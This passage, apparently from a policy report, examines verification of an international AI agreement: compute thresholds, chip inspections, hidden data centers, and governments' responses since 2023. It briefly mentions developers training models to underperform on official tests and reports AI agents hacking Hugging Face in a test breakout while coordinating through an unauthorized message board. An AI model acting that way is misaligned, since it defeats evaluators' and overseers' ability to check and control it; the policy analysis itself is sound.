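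Other tools are still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, but does not address undeclared clusters. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent ways to check compliance, three technical and three that rely on people. They concluded that states could eventually be confident in such checks, but that determined cheats could probably get around the technical ones until research is much further along. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need little new technology, but they work only if someone involved is willing to talk or cannot lie convincingly. If the Organization opened soon, it would have to rely on people and records at first, and add devices as engineers showed that they worked.

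### Inspecting without taking secrets

To ease governments' fear that inspectors would take secrets, Ho and colleagues suggested information-security rules and automated monitoring, perhaps by AI. Shavit made a more concrete proposal, in which a chip owner would at first hand over only hashes of its training transcripts. The data and weights would enter only the trusted cluster, which has no outside connection and reports whether the training run passed. Owners who did not want inspectors in their buildings could send chips, with the storage removed, to a neutral site.

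The trusted cluster is the weak point, because it would briefly hold some of the most valuable files in the world and each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as unfinished. *OPEN-1B* does not address this problem, since its developers published all their training data and had nothing to protect.

Sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A probe that takes ten million readings a second could therefore be used for spying as well as inspection. But their classifier did almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, and the simulated facility meter needed only two readings a second. Coarser sensors should reveal less about a model while still detecting training. Testing how much they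 leak would be a useful next step.

### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

The scope objection was that the Organization could not easily decide which systems to govern. A common answer is a threshold on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Suppose governments require approval for any run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a US executive order once required developers to report. A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, completes about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run at the threshold would need about 32,000 of these chips.

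Better algorithms reduce that number. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table shows how this changes a training run that reaches the same capability. The last column uses Shavit's formula to calculate how many monthly inspections would give a 90 percent chance of catching the run. It assumes that the world has 20 million chips, that each saves a snapshot about every ten days, and that any snapshot from the run counts as evidence.

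| | Operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips to inspect each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 500 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5,400 | 3,000 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 900 | 18,000 |

Inspecting 18,000 chips a month would take about 220 inspectors at Shavit's rate, which is still affordable. A third year would raise the number of inspectors to about 1,300. But the formula covers only chips that inspectors know about, and hidden sites become a problem before the number of inspectors does.

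*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found that satellites can usually detect data centers with the equivalent of 10,000 or more H100 chips, because of their large cooling plants. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Within a year, the run in the table needs fewer than 10,000 chips. Ho and colleagues (2023) cited a slower rate of progress, with computing cost falling tenfold every two years. Even at that rate, the run would need only about 3,200 chips after two years.

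Even large sites could go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips worldwide may have no traceable owner, and they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that their analysis uses public information, so intelligence agencies may do better.

The argument that the Organization need only watch the frontier, where runs are largest, has become weaker since Shavit made a version of it in 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A fixed threshold at that level would have missed them.

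Governments could choose a lower limit. Four treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousandfold difference. The run in the table would fall below a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> within two years. Cutting the limit sixfold every year would keep that run covered, but it would also cover many more developers, most of them probably harmless. Compute still has some value as a warning sign. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and inspectors can count chips before a model exists.

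### Thresholds on capabilities or on companies

A threshold on tested capabilities would address the danger directly. If a model could help an amateur make a chemical weapon, the rule would apply however little the developer had spent on training it. However, the developer must train a model before anyone can test it, and by then someone may already have stolen or misused it. Testing during training would reduce this risk. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the official tests. The tests would need constant updating, so standards could still struggle to keep pace.

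A single general measure would be simpler. In November 2026, The Next Web reported, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. But inspectors could check it without seeing a model's weights, using a method from Liang and colleagues that lets a developer prove how well the model predicts chosen texts. The researchers have timed the method's main operations on models of up to 13 billion parameters. The proof would not show that the tested model was the developer's most capable.

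A threshold on the developer's size, measured by revenue or research spending, would be the easiest to check. Accountants could check it without seeing any code, and better algorithms would not make it obsolete so quickly. It would cover Anthropic's models whether or not each one passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But it could miss a small company with an efficient method. It could also miss a military laboratory with no revenue and a secret budget, which is a serious gap for a body meant to reassure rival governments.

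The three thresholds work better together. Size could determine which companies must open their records, and capability tests could determine what safeguards each model needs. Inspectors would use compute to identify which data centers to watch, including those of governments. Most of this could start with existing methods for large, well-known companies, but none of the methods tested so far can reliably find a secret project that needs only 900 chips.

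## Diplomatic evidence: what governments have accepted and refused since 2023

Better inspection tools would help the Organization little if governments kept its inspectors out. Since 2023 governments have agreed to compare evidence, test models together and keep talking, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to let an international body check its AI developers.

### The agency that UN advisers declined to recommend

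In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was open to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. The Security Council held its first meeting on AI a month later. At the meeting, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

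In October 2023, Guterres set up the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts, and asked it to consider, among other things, what a new agency might do and when. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not "currently recommend" creating one.

Some of their reasons were practical. They had concentrated on near-term risks and thought a large new institution would be hard to build. They also doubted the analogies with nuclear weapons and civil aviation. They expected AI weapons to be cheap to build and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons. Civilian aircraft are easy to tell from military ones, so ICAO can audit civil aviation without inspecting anyone's air force. A general-purpose model can serve both civilian and military customers, so inspecting a commercial AI developer may also mean inspecting a military supplier. This helps to explain why the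 United States and China accept ICAO's auditors but might refuse the Organization's.

The experts proposed seven measures instead of an agency: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a network and a fund to help poorer countries build capacity, a framework for training data, and a small office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest. The exchange would keep a register of existing standards and look for gaps. By the experts' count, the main standards bodies had published 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, without agreeing on what "safety" or "fairness" means. The package therefore included weak versions of the Organization's first two functions, standard setting and implementation support, but left out compliance monitoring.

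The experts said they might change their minds if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated, because states might then need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce. Possible thresholds included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence.

The world has arguably already crossed the first threshold. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were a swarm built by OpenAI, and they coordinated through an unauthorized message board. A skeptic could reply that everyone knows whose agents they were, and that a breakout from a test does not make a system uncontrollable. The advisory body offered no measure for settling such a dispute and left the decision to member states, so a government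 that dislikes the idea of an agency can always say that the threshold has not been reached. The experts also warned that AI moves so fast that a response may come too late if it waits for a threat to emerge, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to wait. They proposed that scientists watch for new dangers in the meantime, but this helps only if governments act on what the scientists report.

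### Who was left out

The advisory body also found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. These included 48 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group that covers Western Europe, North America and their close partners. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven.

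The count somewhat overstates the exclusion. The seven initiatives include statements by the G7 and the G20, which most countries could not have joined. The count also omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, which suggests that almost every government will endorse a non-binding text on AI.

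Most of the 118 countries have no company near the AI frontier, so their absence matters more for fairness than for immediate safety. It could matter for safety later, because a developer could avoid strict rules by building its data centers in a country that had never accepted those rules.

### What governments built instead

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park where both the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks. A network of institutes followed in 2024. China was not among its ten founding members, which were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

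The institutes compare their testing methods and have run joint tests on the same models. Standards for dangerous capabilities depend on this work. But the network has no authority over its members, so governments can ignore its findings without breaking any rule.

The most binding text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which the United States signed that month. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report to one another on how they do so. However, the convention exempts national security and lets each government choose how to apply it to private companies, so it could leave the training of a frontier model almost unaffected.

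The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's members serve as individuals and assess existing research without prescribing policy. In these respects the panel resembles the Commission on Frontier AI, the consensus-building body that Ho and colleagues proposed alongside the Organization. The panel can work quickly, and it published an account of the Hugging Face attack within about two months. Every government can discuss such findings in the Dialogue, but none has to act on them.

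China, meanwhile, has founded its own organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered there. Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Neither the United States nor any EU country signed. The signatories thus came mainly from the regions where the advisory body had found most of the excluded states.

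The Chinese-led WAICO has a similar name to the Organization but may not have similar powers. Its agreement commits it to promoting international cooperation and global governance, and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That summary mentions no power to set standards, inspect developers or judge whether members comply. WAICO may acquire such powers, or its founding text may already include some, but nothing announced at the signing shows that China has accepted outside checks on its own companies.

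### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. On 23 September France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI gives people easier access to dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise, which would make it a matter of international security and so the Council's business.

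The Council heard from three company leaders and from Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel and was one of the eleven authors of the 2023 paper. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their requests:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments and experts could share newly found vulnerabilities.
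- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests, notification of serious incidents, and a way for states to verify each other's commitments.
- Bengio called for a shared definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.
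- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company the agents had attacked, suggested requiring developers to share full records of what their agents do. He also warned against concentrating AI in a few companies or countries.

Most of these requests concern standards and incident reports. Amodei's call for verification comes closest to the Organization's monitoring function, but none of the four asked for a new institution, according to Xinhua's account. Altman was apparently asking for less than in 2023, when he and his colleagues wanted an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. But he told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

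The companies' support is useful but easy to overvalue, because a common standard would spare them from satisfying many different regulators and they would probably help write it. Their requests would be more persuasive evidence if they had also offered to admit international inspectors before any treaty required it.

The US government rejected new institutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported. He also said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralized control of AI by international bodies, as the Arms Control Association's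 *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported. He did not reject dialogue itself, and he said that Washington wanted its allies and partners to share in AI's benefits.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke mostly about access and independence. He said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, urged governments to promote open-source models, and warned against cliques that force others to take sides, ABC News reported. China is more supportive of global governance in principle than the United States is. But a right to choose any technology is hard to reconcile with certification backed by import bans, and such bans would be hard to enforce against open-source models.

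Britain offered a way around the deadlock when Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that his government would use its leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes both AI powers, and in 2009 it created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system and is not based on a treaty. But the G20 works by consensus, so Washington could block a similar body for AI by withholding its agreement.

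The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents, separate from the UN's work. Such a deal might give each government earlier warning of an accident that began in the other's country, but it would not have helped Australia learn of the Medicare breach.

### A framework within a year

Two months later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for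 oversight. The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also said that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

This is close to the Organization's remit, although Guterres called for a framework without saying who would run it. The Barbados summit's own declaration emphasized capacity, urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of computing power. For many poorer countries, access to AI is at least as pressing as control of it. A standards body that offered them only obligations would have trouble recruiting them, which is a practical reason for generous implementation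 support.

Guterres will leave office before the deadline. He steps down in December 2026 and his successor starts in January 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*. The next Secretary-General could quietly drop the plan or adopt it, but if adopted, it would still need governments to negotiate it.

### How much the refusals prove

The American refusals are strong evidence that an inspectorate covering the frontier states is not feasible now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the United States, and a body that could not enter their data centers would miss much of frontier AI development. The Security Council could not impose inspections either, because the United States could veto them.

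The refusals are weaker evidence against common standards. Kratsios objected to global governance and new structures, but American experts still work with Chinese experts on the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Washington might still object to a modest body that published tests and trained regulators if it looked like the first step toward an inspectorate, so the founders would have to decide whether to rule out monitoring at the start. Ruling it out would make the body easier to create but would do little about rivalry between the great powers.

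China's position is harder to judge because nobody has tested it. While the United States refuses, China can praise global governance without any risk of having to admit inspectors to Hangzhou or Shenzhen. The same is true of other governments that spoke in favor. Only a draft treaty with inspection clauses would test whether China and these governments mean what they say.

None of this shows what governments will want in five years. American policy has already changed once. In 2024 the United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, signed the Council of Europe's convention and hosted the first meeting of the safety institutes' network. In February 2025, under a new president, it declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed. Another administration could return to the earlier policy just as quickly.

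An early refusal may be temporary, but a serious danger and a long wait do not guarantee that a government will change its mind. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, yet both countries joined the IAEA in 1957 and later the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, and 25 years later that convention still has no inspectorate.

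Sensors that reveal little about a model would ease the fear of espionage, but they would not address Kratsios's stated objection, which was to constraining AI development at all. A serious accident might overcome that objection, as might evidence that a rival was about to build something that neither side could control.

### Who performs the Organization's functions today

Several bodies and agreements already do parts of the Organization's proposed work. Of those in the table, only the ISO and IEC's committee writes standards with both the United States and China taking part. The only compliance monitoring listed is self-reporting under the Council of Europe's convention. "Not stated" means public accounts of the agreement do not mention the function.

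| Body or agreement | Standard setting | Implementation support | Compliance monitoring | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI (SC 42) | Yes, voluntary | No | No | Takes part | Takes part |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods only | Technical exchange among members | No | Founding member | Not a founding member |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, binding but general | Little | Self-reports | Signed in 2024 | Has not signed |
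| UN scientific panel | No | No | No | No government seats | No government seats |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | Open to all states | Open to all states |
| WAICO | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not a founding member | Founding member |
| US–China deal on AI incidents | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Party | Party |
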